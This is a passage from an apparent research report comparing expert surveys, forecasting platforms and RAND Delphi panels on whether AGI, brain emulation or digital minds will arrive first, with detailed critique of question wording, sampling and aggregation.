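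This question sets an upper limit on respondents' probability that emulation will arrive before AGI, at least for those who think a working human emulation would be conscious and so count as a digital mind. The limit could be far above their actual probability, since the question also covers conscious machine learning systems.

Respondents who expected AGI first said that companies have stronger incentives to build it, that economically valuable work may not require subjective experience, and that AGI could make digital minds much easier to create. Some expected AGI soon and emulation much later, and thought emulation could come first only if governments coordinated a moratorium on AGI built with machine learning.

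The few who argued the other way mostly gave reasons why digital minds *could* come first. For example, a mind might need less intelligence than AGI requires, and it would not need a robot body to do physical work. Others thought digital minds might already exist. One suggestion was that minds made deliberately would probably come after AGI, but accidental ones could come earlier as a by-product of making AI more capable.

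Several respondents noticed ambiguities in the question:

- "Almost all" tasks has no exact meaning. One person took it to mean matching or exceeding people at 99% of US jobs.
- AGI could arrive when a system is *able* to match people at their work, or only when businesses actually use it that way. Those dates could be years apart.
- One person was unsure whether to assume that digital minds would be created at all. Caviola and Saad intended no such assumption.
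- Whether a system has a human-sized capacity for welfare may depend on how one counts minds. A chatbot that holds millions of conversations at once could be one mind or millions.

The median estimate gave digital minds a 27.5% chance of arriving before AGI, but the remaining 72.5% includes the possibility that they never arrive at all. The median chance that anyone would ever create a digital mind was 73%. Dividing 27.5 by 73 suggests that digital minds, if they do arrive, have about a 38% chance of arriving before AGI. This figure is rough because it divides one median by another, but it is noticeably closer to even odds than 27.5%.

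Emulation makes the question even harder to answer, because a human emulation that could do almost any job might itself count as AGI, in which case the two would arrive together. Some respondents also could not tell whether the "machine learning" category was meant to include certain brain simulations.

### From 2011 to 2025

The similar figures for emulation in the two main polls are a coincidence and don't show that opinion has stayed the same, because the polls measured different things. In 2011, 25% of respondents thought emulation was the most likely route to human-level ability. In 2025, respondents gave brain simulation a mean probability of 18% of being the first route to consciousness, or about 23% if one leaves out the possibility that no digital mind ever exists.

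The form of the question matters as much as its subject. If all 67 respondents in 2025 had held the median view, and Caviola and Saad had asked them to circle one option, as on the 2011 form, all of them would have circled machine learning and none would have circled brain simulation. The 2011 form also had no option for "never", and its "substantially inspired by biology" option does not correspond to any single category from 2025. Many machine learning systems use artificial neural networks, which some people would call brain-inspired.

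One respondent in 2025 said that people expected digital minds to arrive before AGI until large language models appeared, and that they now expect the reverse. The respondent doubted that the evidence justified this change, and suggested that AI may have advanced gradually enough for people to keep raising their standard for consciousness, so that they now dismissed systems that would have seemed conscious had they appeared suddenly ten years earlier. Neither poll can confirm that expectations changed, because nobody asked a comparable group the 2025 question before large language models.

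The polls do support a weaker conclusion. In 2011, a quarter of the respondents at one specialist conference considered emulation the likeliest route to a human-level machine. By the mid-2020s, a large group of forecasters on Metaculus gave it almost no chance of coming first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* goes further and says that basically everyone who has thought about the matter sees little overlap between the likely dates of AGI and emulation. That fits the Metaculus forecast, but the claim about "everyone" is based on the writer's impression, not a poll.

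### Who chose to answer

Sandberg and Bostrom described their poll of attendees at a machine intelligence conference as an informal survey of a self-selected group, and warned that some respondents had come in groups whose members probably shared opinions. The conference programme (Future of Humanity Institute, 2011) included a talk by Demis Hassabis on combining neuroscience with machine learning to build AGI, and one by the emulation researcher Koene. An audience interested in such talks was likely to take brain-based routes more seriously than most AI researchers did. Müller and Bostrom's results suggest the same, since support for emulation was high among people who attended AGI conferences and absent among the cited authors who replied.

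The low response rate is a separate problem. A rate of 41% implies that about 85 people could have filled in the 2011 form, and about 53 of them did not answer the question about the brain. Emulation's share of the whole conference could therefore have been anywhere from 9%, if none of those 53 favoured it, to 72%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot rule them out.

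Some people refuse because they reject the question. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI research, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To check whether such refusals had distorted their results, they chose 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them to reply, but only three did. Their answers did not suggest that non-respondents expected human-level AI later, but three people are far too few to settle the matter, and the comparison covered only dates, not research approaches.

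Caviola and Saad recruited mainly through research groups, professional contacts and people who had written about consciousness or AI welfare. They warned that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. This would make "never" look less likely than it should. The effect on whether machine learning or brain simulation is expected to come first is harder to predict, because enthusiasts for both conscious chatbots and uploading have reasons to take part.

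Answers also varied greatly between professions. The median estimate of the chance of a digital mind by 2040 was 50% among the AI specialists but only 15% among the seven professional forecasters. Participants also had to predict their own group's median, and part of their payment depended on the accuracy of that prediction. On average, the AI specialists guessed 32%, well below the actual median. They may have overestimated their colleagues' caution, or overlooked that specialists who agree to take a survey about digital minds may expect them sooner than other specialists do.

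## Surveys that date each technology separately

Few researchers have asked experts in what order technologies will arrive, but many have asked when each will arrive. Comparing each field's own forecasts gives an implied order. The median neuroscientist puts the first human brain emulation at about 2125, while most recent forecasts put AGI at 2050 or earlier. AGI will probably come first, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how the question about AI is worded.

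### When neuroscientists expect emulation

The main source for emulation is *What are memories made of*, for which Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, Emil Kendziorra and Andrew McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 had presented work at a conference on computational neuroscience. They dated the first emulation of each of three species, and the median answers were:

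| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a tiny worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The order of the three species is the most trustworthy part of the table, because the same people dated all three using the same definition, and whatever delays work on mice will probably delay work on humans too.

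The human date is also coarse. Respondents had to pick from a list that went up in ten-year steps to 2095 and then offered only 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never", so anyone whose estimate lay between 2110 and 2137 would have rounded it to 2125.

The definition was also demanding, because an emulation had to copy the original brain's internal workings so closely that its behaviour was indistinguishable from the original's. For a human, that is close to uploading. An emulation that had lost most of the original's memories but could still hold down a job would not qualify, and might arrive much earlier.

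The headline figure of 312 is also higher than the number of people who dated emulation. Only 230 answered every mandatory question, and the section on emulation came fifth out of six. Some people who found the idea absurd may have given up when they reached that section, which would make the dates too early.

CryoDAO, a Swiss research association, paid for the survey, according to a preprint of *What are memories made of*. Kendziorra runs a company that preserves people after death, and McKenzie works for a brain preservation organisation. Both have an interest in emulation being possible, though a median date as late as 2125 does little to promote their work.

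### When forecasters expect AGI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so nearly all of the 14-year shift happened in little more than a year.

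When the survey was repeated in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers answered. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution, found by AI, to one of these problems.

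The newest panel data come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which has polled AI experts, superforecasters and the public regularly since June 2025. Most of its superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains. In April and May 2026 the institute asked for dates for AGI, and it published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its AGI is a commercial system that meets two conditions:

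- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

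People who run AI companies expect AGI much sooner. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, saw a 50% chance by 2028 of "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expected full AGI, which would cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. In November 2026 he raised the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). His colleague Demis Hassabis expected AGI, by which he meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

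| Forecaster | Asked | What has to arrive | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Machines able to do every task | 2047 |
| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AI better than top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters (same panel) | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | AI able to do most people's cognitive tasks | Before 2028 |

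Definitions explain only some of these differences. The institute's definition of AGI doesn't require robots, so AGI in that sense should be easier to build than a machine that can do every task. Its experts also answered two and a half years after the AI researchers, following very rapid progress. Yet their median date is three years later than the one the AI researchers gave in 2023.

### Sixty-nine years from a change of wording

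The most awkward result for anyone comparing dates is that the 2023 survey gave a 50% date of 2047 for machines being able to do every task, but 2116 for every occupation being fully automatable. Grace and colleagues put the occupation question to 774 of the researchers, defining full automation as machines doing the job better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every job.

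The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds, so it is not peculiar to one sample. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it, but they point to two differences between the questions. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents estimated when four particular jobs, including surgeon and lorry driver, would be automated, and named a job they thought would be among the last. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. The second difference is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

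*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But both versions of the question excluded deployment by telling respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption," although some may have thought about adoption anyway.

The same survey contains a similar inconsistency over a shorter period. 80,000 Hours notes in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that researchers gave about a 25% chance that machines would be able to do every task by the early 2030s. Their median estimate of the chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was only 5%. Since that job consists of tasks, the second probability should be at least as high as the first.

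The format of the question also affects the answers. Half of the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The neuroscientists all answered in the first format, so the fairest AI date to compare with theirs is about 2040, which makes the gap wider.

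If AGI means machines that can do every task, its forecast date is 78 years before that of human brain emulation, but the gap shrinks to nine years if AGI means machines that can do every occupation. The neuroscientists' answers couldn't show a nine-year difference, because anyone who expected emulation in 2116 would have had to tick 2125.

Question wording may affect emulation forecasts just as much, but nobody has measured this. Some neuroscientists commented that they were unsure what counted as an emulation. If different wording moved the neuroscientists' median forecast for human emulation 69 years earlier, it would be 2056.

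### Putting the dates on the same scale

Even with perfect definitions, 2050 and 2125 would not be directly comparable. The panel's 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, whereas the neuroscientists could answer "Never", so their 2125 is unconditional. Multiplying the panel's percentages by the 80% chance it gave AGI of arriving before 2100 removes the condition. The chance of AGI is then 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100, which puts the 50% date at roughly 2057.

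These figures allow a rough estimate of which technology will come first. If the two dates are independent, and the chance that each technology has arrived rises in a straight line from zero in 2026 through the published points, AGI has about a 74% chance of coming first. Emulation has about a 12% chance of coming first and arriving before 2100, and there is a 14% chance that neither arrives this century.

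That 12% is probably too high. About half of it comes from emulations that arrive before 2075, and the straight line makes these as likely in the 2030s as in the 2070s. Emulation still needs many steps, so most of that chance should fall near the end of the period, when AGI is more likely to exist already.

The researchers also combined individual answers differently. For the AI survey, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The neuroscientists' dates are the median answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) stresses that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

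In an invented example, three forecasters each give a technology a constant yearly chance of arriving, with medians of 10, 20 and 200 years. The middle answer is 20 years, but the average of the three curves does not reach 50% until between 25 and 26 years, because the most sceptical forecaster's curve rises so slowly. The averaged curve is therefore more sensitive than the middle answer to how far away sceptics put the technology.

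The hardest difference to correct for is how much help each group expected from AI, which the emulation question does not mention. AI researchers' median answers gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within thirty years, which would be by 2077 if high-level machine intelligence arrived in 2047. A neuroscientist who accepted those figures could still defend 2125 for emulation, but only by arguing that emulation is unusually hard to speed up.

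The median of 2125 suggests most of the neuroscientists either ignored AGI or doubted it would help much. If so, their date is more useful for forecasting which technology will arrive first, because that forecast depends on when emulation would arrive without AGI. However, some respondents may have assumed substantial help from AI, and the published medians combine both groups.

A better question would state whether to assume help from AI. OpenAI did something similar by asking researchers to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI. Of the 250 respondents, 97.6% expected AI to bring it sooner, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). OpenAI sells AI, and the answers are expectations rather than measurements, but the question separates the date without AI from the effect of AI. A survey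 could ask neuroscientists to date emulation in the same way.

### Who answered, and when

Only 15% of the AI researchers invited in 2023 responded, along with 12% of the invited memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists. All three groups knew little about the questions before they agreed to take part, which limits self-selection bias. The neuroscientists' invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for uploading had no special reason to accept it. Among the AI researchers, only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.

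That last figure suggests that people with strong views about AGI did not dominate the sample, but it also means that most of the dates came from people who had given the subject little thought.

Smaller surveys of people who *have* thought about it face the opposite problem. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Half of their median dates for AGI fell within a narrow range, between about 2032 and 2037. This agreement is partly a result of who gets invited. As one commenter pointed out, people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to see AI safety as pressing, and so less likely to become leaders in it.

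The forecasts were also made in different years, and opinions change quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks individuals because a group's forecast can change when its membership does, even if nobody changes their mind. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who forecast AGI for the AI Futures Project, moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. The neuroscientists answered their survey in 2024, and nobody knows whether they would still say 2125.

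Recent results suggest that the AGI dates are too late. Todd, who sits on the institute's panel, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but AI had reached 94% by September. Experts underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters underestimated it even more, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

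Todd's comparison has limits as a guide to AGI. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment, and the institute defines AGI by performance across whole occupations. Predicting too late a date for a mathematics test doesn't prove that their AGI dates are equally late. The neuroscientists, whose earliest median date is 2045, for the worm, have had no comparable check. The correction therefore applies only to the AGI forecasts, and it widens AGI's lead.

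A political decision could narrow the lead again. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Respondents to the 2023 question had to assume no major disruption to science, and it is unclear whether a deliberate pause would count as one. A long pause that spared neuroscience would delay AGI without delaying emulation, so it could change which arrives first.

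### Brain implants and nanotechnology

*The Asilomar Survey* (Nijboer, Clausen and colleagues, 2013) questioned 145 brain-computer interface researchers at a 2010 conference in California. Among other things, it asked when they expected various products to reach the market, including aids for disabled people, brain-controlled artificial limbs and devices for healthy users. But a device for healthy users could be a gaming headset, which would not come close to extending a person's thinking. Even an accurate forecast of its launch would therefore be of little use in predicting whether brain-computer integration will arrive before AGI.

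A survey may ask about the dangers of molecular nanotechnology without asking when it will exist. Sandberg and Bostrom polled participants at a 2008 Oxford conference for their *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. The median participant gave a 25% chance that weapons based on molecular nanotechnology would kill at least a million people before 2100, and a 10% chance that superintelligent AI would do so. Weapons cannot kill anyone before they exist, so the first answer implies at least a 25% chance of molecular nanotechnology by 2100. The same reasoning gives at least 10% for superintelligence. Because both figures are minimums, they don't show which technology participants thought more likely to arrive by then. A respondent might have been almost certain that superintelligence would arrive first but expected it to be harmless.

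Neither survey gives a year to compare with 2050 or 2125. Any ranking of all four technologies that combines survey dates for AGI and emulation with guesses for the other two is much weaker than the comparison between AGI and emulation alone.

### What forecasting platforms add

Forecasting platforms solve some of these problems. Members can revise their answers at any time, so the forecasts for different technologies can all be current on the same day. Questions also come with written rules for deciding the outcome, so members are less likely to interpret "AGI" differently.

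The AGI forecasts on Metaculus have changed quickly. Grace and colleagues note that the median date was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. Sarma and colleagues describe a larger change over a longer period, from about fifty years away to about five, even for questions that require skill with robots.

Strict rules can make a question harder to understand. The Forecasting Research Institute wants questions that it can score later, so it sometimes asks panellists to predict the panel's own future opinions. It once asked what percentage of panellists in 2030 would choose a "rapid progress" scenario, and first reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that these are different quantities. A forecaster who is 60% sure of rapid progress might expect almost everyone to choose it if it happens and almost no one if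 it doesn't. The institute corrected the wording but maintained that its main findings stood. Its AGI question is also about what panellists will agree on, so the resulting dates partly measure how quickly experts will concede that AGI has arrived.

In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters who were asked directly about the order gave emulation a 1.3% chance of coming first, counting only cases in which at least one route succeeds before 2060. Under the same condition, the rough calculation from the surveys gives emulation a chance of about 9%, seven times as high.

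Most of this difference comes from the assumed date of AGI. If AGI has a constant yearly chance of arriving from 2025 onwards, with the Metaculus median of 2031, and the neuroscientists' dates for emulation stay the same, emulation's chance of coming first falls to about 2%, close to the direct forecast. Evidence about AGI in the next decade is therefore more useful for judging whether emulation could still come first than a better estimate of whether emulation will take 80 years or 120.

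## Delphi panels since 1964 and how their forecasts turned out

A Delphi survey questions the same experts several times, shows them the group's answers between rounds and lets them change their own, whereas most surveys of AI researchers and neuroscientists question each person once. RAND, an American research organisation, developed the method in the late 1940s and published its best-known Delphi forecast in 1964. That forecast gave dates for both a highly intelligent machine and a direct link between brain and computer. The experts correctly predicted that the machine would come first, but it arrived more than thirty years later than they forecast.

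### How the rounds work

For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the 82 worked or consulted for RAND. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 people per panel replied to each one.

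The panellists did not debate face to face. Gordon and Helmer wanted to avoid the usual problems of committees, where a persuasive speaker can sway the group and people are reluctant to abandon an opinion they have stated in public. The science panel's four rounds went as follows:

1. Panellists named inventions and breakthroughs that they considered both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Their replies produced a list of 49 items.
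2. They divided 100% of probability for each item among several periods, such as 1965–68, with the last options being "later" and "never". Gordon and Helmer used the answers to work out the year by which each person gave the item a 50% chance. They then found the median of those years and the quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers.
3. Panellists saw ten items on which they broadly agreed, and could object. They gave new dates for 17 others, and the form asked anyone with an unusually early or late date to explain it.
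4. For the items still in dispute, they saw the majority's view beside the minority's reasons, and gave final dates.

One item was the control of some hereditary defects by modifying genes. The median forecast moved from 1993 to 2000 and stayed there in the last round. The middle half of the answers narrowed from 1982–2033 to 1990–2010. Across all the repeated questions, this range typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width.

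Some of the agreement came from changing the question. The median date for popular use of "personality control drugs" moved from 2050 to 1983, but by then the item referred to widespread, socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs to change personality, which is easier to imagine soon. Gordon and Helmer could only guess that the clearer wording had narrowed the ranges, and they were even less sure why the medians had moved.

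### Intelligent machines before brain links

The automation panel's question about machine intelligence changed even more. Gordon and Helmer first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and at least a quarter of the panel answered "never". They then asked about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the median forecast was 1995. For the last round, they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. Panellists also saw a minority argument that this would take less than twenty years, because researchers would have solved general pattern recognition by then. The final median was 1990.

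The panel had answered an easier question; it had not become more confident that computers would surpass humanity. An AI can do very well on an IQ test and still fall short of AGI, so the 1990 date is a forecast of an important step towards AGI.

| Item | Panel | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | Automation | 1990 | 1984–2000 |
| Direct link to a computer that extends a person's intelligence | Automation | 2010 | 1985–2600 |
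| The same link | Science | 2020 | 1990–never |
| Education by recording information directly on the brain | Science | 2600 | 1997–never |

The implied order is an intelligent machine, then brain-computer integration, then a way to write knowledge into a brain. Neither panel's final list included brain emulation or molecular nanotechnology.

AI systems met the description of the machine in the 2020s, and no device yet extends a healthy person's intelligence through a direct link, so the panels ordered this pair correctly. They did worse with physical work. The automation panel expected robots to be widely used for housework, refuse collection and sewer inspection no later than the high-IQ machine arrived, but robots that do general housework are still rare.

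The medians don't show how many panellists would have given the same order. At least three-quarters of the automation panel expected the machine by 2000, and at least half expected the brain link in 2010 or later. If the same people answered both questions, at least a quarter must have put the machine first. The true share was probably much higher, but calculating it would require both dates from each panellist.

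Gordon and Helmer also measured how quickly agreement among the panelists fell as events got further away. If the median date for an event was *x* years away, the middle half of the answers typically ran from two-thirds of *x* to five-thirds of *x*. By this rule, the ranges for two events overlap unless one event is at least two and a half times as far away as the other. The machine was 26 years away in 1964, so its range would overlap with that of any later event expected before about 2029, including the brain link, which was expected in 2010 or 2020.

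Several panels also gave the year by which they were 90% confident that an event would have happened, which was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year. The ratio would be 3.3 for a technology with a constant yearly chance of arriving, and it is 1.8 in the earlier example of emulation as four equal stages in sequence. The experts either answered as if breakthroughs needed several steps or were overconfident. Overconfidence better explains the forecast for the machine, which still had not arrived by about 2011, the 90% year implied by a ratio of 1.8.

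### Counting the pairs

Bauman (2020) reviewed the study for RAND in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, and counted oral contraception, artificial organs and automated translation among the successes, and the control of gravity and of ageing among the failures. Such a list counts a technology as a full success even if it arrived decades late, so it is weak evidence of whether the forecasts got the dates or the order right.

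Counting the pairs of items that arrived in the predicted order tests that order directly. The table below uses six items from the science and automation panels. Where the report's text gives no exact median, the item's position in the panel's ranked list places it between two known dates. The arrival dates are rough, and each depends on what counts as arrival.

| Item | Panel's median | Arrival |
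|---|---|---|
| Automated language translation | 1971–75 | 2015 |
| Implanted artificial organs | 1975–83 | 1982 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | Not yet |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 2020s |
| Genetic correction of some hereditary defects | 2000 | 2000 |
| Brain-computer link that extends intelligence | 2020 | Not yet |

Six items make 15 pairs, of which 14 are comparable. The panels ordered nine of those correctly, a concordance of 0.64, where guessing would average 0.5.

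Translation accounts for two of the five errors. The panel placed it first, but artificial organs and gene therapy came before it. Its date of 2015 is based on reading "automated language translators" as translators good enough for everyday use. The US Air Force was already using rough machine translations of Russian in 1970. If a scorer counts those, the panel ordered all of translation's pairs correctly and the concordance rises to 11/14, or 0.79.

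The automation panel's version of the item specified "correct grammar", which shows that the experts saw the ambiguity, but it still did not define how many errors a translator may make. The panel placed the item between 1974 and 1979.

Six hand-picked items cannot show how accurate the whole study was. Scoring every item would mean putting a date on events such as education becoming "a respectable leisure pastime", which the automation panel ranked sixth. Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for the exact date of a gradual change.

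Other items became obsolete before anyone could fulfil them. The automation panel expected people to print newspapers at home from a remote source some time between 1990 and 2010. People now read the news on screens, so the home-printed newspaper may never become common. Evans (2017) used the study in *Asking the wrong questions* to argue that when technology changes fundamentally, forecasters tend to make predictions about the wrong things. A concordance score handles this badly because it treats the home-printed newspaper as still to come, even though a better technology has taken its place.

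### Money can change the order

The space panel agreed closely about events in the next 15 years. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetable that space specialists expected to follow. The first part of the timetable proved correct, and people landed on the Moon in 1969. The panel also expected a permanent lunar base by 1984 and a landing on Mars by 2000, and neither has happened.

The panel ranked a crewed landing on Mars just ahead of small unmanned probes leaving the solar system. The United States launched the first such probe, Pioneer 10, in 1972. Cuts to the space budget changed the order as well as the dates, because sending people to Mars needed decades of generous funding, while the probe needed only one modest project.

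The weapons panel handled funding better, giving one date that assumed funding continued as usual and another that assumed a crash programme. It estimated that a crash programme would at least halve the wait for more than half of the weapons. In an invented example, technology A is 20 years away and technology B is 30. If only B gets a crash programme, and this halves its wait to 15 years, B arrives first. A forecast of the order in which these technologies will arrive is therefore partly a forecast of what governments and investors will choose to fund.

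When the weapons panel later gave a single date for each weapon, without being told what to assume about funding, its answers varied more. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the extra uncertainty about whether a crash programme would happen. Asking for one date with a crash programme and another without it shows whether experts disagree about the technology or about the politics. Few surveys about when AGI or emulation will arrive ask for both.

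### National surveys

Governments later used Delphi on a much larger scale. *A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys* (Belton, 2022) reviewed surveys going back to the 1960s. The surveys averaged about 2,000 participants and had as many as 450 items. Because their lists covered so many fields, they might help in comparing forecast dates across fields.

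However, these surveys often drop the part of the method that is supposed to improve the answers. Belton and colleagues found that organisers seldom asked participants for their reasons, and often summarised them poorly for the next round when they did. The numerical summaries had problems too. These shortcomings are understandable given the length of the forms. At one minute per item, 450 items take seven and a half hours, even without any explanations.

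If participants see only the group's median, they learn that others disagree but not why. Someone who moves towards the median may be deferring to better-informed colleagues or conforming, and the results look the same either way. Belton and colleagues suspected that some of the design choices were political, since a government may want to show that it has consulted widely.

Japan has repeated its surveys for long enough to compare their forecasts with later events. In *Validity of foresight derived from the evaluation of past activities in Japan*, Yokoo and Okuwada (2012) concluded that the surveys gave useful ideas about technology's long-term direction, but that their effectiveness varied by field. That variation is a particular problem for forecasting which technology will arrive first, because a good date for one technology is of limited help if the date for its rival comes from a field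 where the method works badly. Yokoo and Okuwada also called for a better balance between majority and minority opinions, since a survey that publishes only the consensus can hide the view that turns out to be right.

Brandes assessed the British foresight programme and found that experts were too optimistic about the near future. Brandes also suspected that some had answered strategically. A researcher who knows a ministry will read the results has a reason to say a breakthrough is close, particularly if it needs more funding.

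A panellist in Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study objected that publishing a forecast could change the outcome, which might make an honest forecast logically impossible. Gordon and Helmer replied by defining *f*(*x*) as the chance that an event happens if forecasters announce a probability of *x*. An honest forecaster needs a value of *x* for which *f*(*x*) = *x*, so that the announcement remains true after people react to it.

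Suppose that a technology has a 20% chance of success if forecasters announce 0%, and that each extra percentage point they announce attracts enough funding to add half a point to that chance. Then *f*(*x*) = 0.2 + 0.5*x*, and the consistent forecast is 40%, because announcing 40% makes the chance of success 40%. At least one such value exists as long as the public's reaction changes smoothly with the announcement. This shows that an honest forecast is possible, but not that anyone has an incentive to make one.

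### Specialists and their own fields

Experts also tend to be more optimistic about their own speciality than people with broader knowledge are, a finding particularly associated with the economist Gunther Tichy. Self-interest is one possible explanation, but the bias could arise without it. People choose to work on topics they think will succeed. They also see promising results first, while the obstacles that delay a finished product, such as manufacturing, regulation and cost, often lie outside their field.

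A specialist's optimism would not affect the order if it shortened every wait by the same proportion. In practice, it affects one technology more than the others. Suppose that AGI and emulation are both 40 years away, and that specialists shorten the wait for their own field by a quarter but judge the other field correctly:

| Who gives the dates | AGI | Emulation | Implied order |
|---|---|---|---|
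| AI researchers date both | 30 years | 40 years | AGI first |
| Neuroscientists date both | 40 years | 30 years | Emulation first |
| Each group dates its own field | 30 years | 30 years | Tie |

Asking each group to forecast its own field works best here, but only because both groups are equally biased. If neuroscientists were cautious about emulation and AI researchers were not cautious about AGI, the comparison would be biased towards AGI arriving first.

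Large surveys have a less obvious version of the problem, because the proportion of specialists differs from item to item. Suppose that, for both AGI and emulation, specialists answer 30 years and everyone else answers 40. If specialists make up 60% of those who answer about AGI but only 40% of those who answer about emulation, the medians are 30 and 40 years, although the means differ by only two years.

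The 1964 study contains only weak evidence of this bias. The automation panel, which was closer to computing, expected the brain-computer link ten years before the science panel did. The panels were so small, and their answers so widely spread, that the difference could easily be chance. Gordon and Helmer also let volunteers from one panel answer another's questions, so the panels were not purely groups of specialists.

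They regretted that less-informed answers had diluted those of the real experts, and suggested that respondents rate their own competence on each question. Organisers could then give more weight to the people who know most. If specialists are also the most optimistic, this weighting makes the bias worse. It would be safer to use the ratings to publish the specialists' dates and everyone else's separately, so that readers can see whether the predicted order of arrival depends on which group they trust.

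There is little good historical evidence that specialists' forecasts are more accurate, which would justify giving them the extra weight. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the specific subject. These individual predictions predate Delphi, so they do not test whether the method can make better use of specialists.

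Even an unbiased specialist has trouble comparing two fields. A neuroscientist knows which problems in brain scanning have resisted ten years of work, but may know AI mainly through its successes, because those make the news. The reverse is true of an AI researcher. Neither has a common measure of the difficulty remaining in each field, and sharing median forecasts does not provide one. Sharing the reasons behind the forecasts might, if each group explained what still has to go right.

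### Sackman's critique and the case for Delphi

RAND itself published the harshest attack on the method, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). It examined about 150 Delphi studies and related works, and judged the usual form of the method against professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. Three of its objections apply directly to forecasts of the order in which technologies will arrive.

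Sackman's first objection was that vague questions produce answers nobody can interpret. The 1964 items on translation and personality drugs are good examples. His second was that organisers had no consistent definition of an expert, so another team could not repeat their selection, and in many cases laymen gave much the same answers as the supposed experts. He also argued that the agreement Delphi produces comes from group suggestion and is not a real consensus, because panellists learn where the middle of the group's answers is and move towards it.

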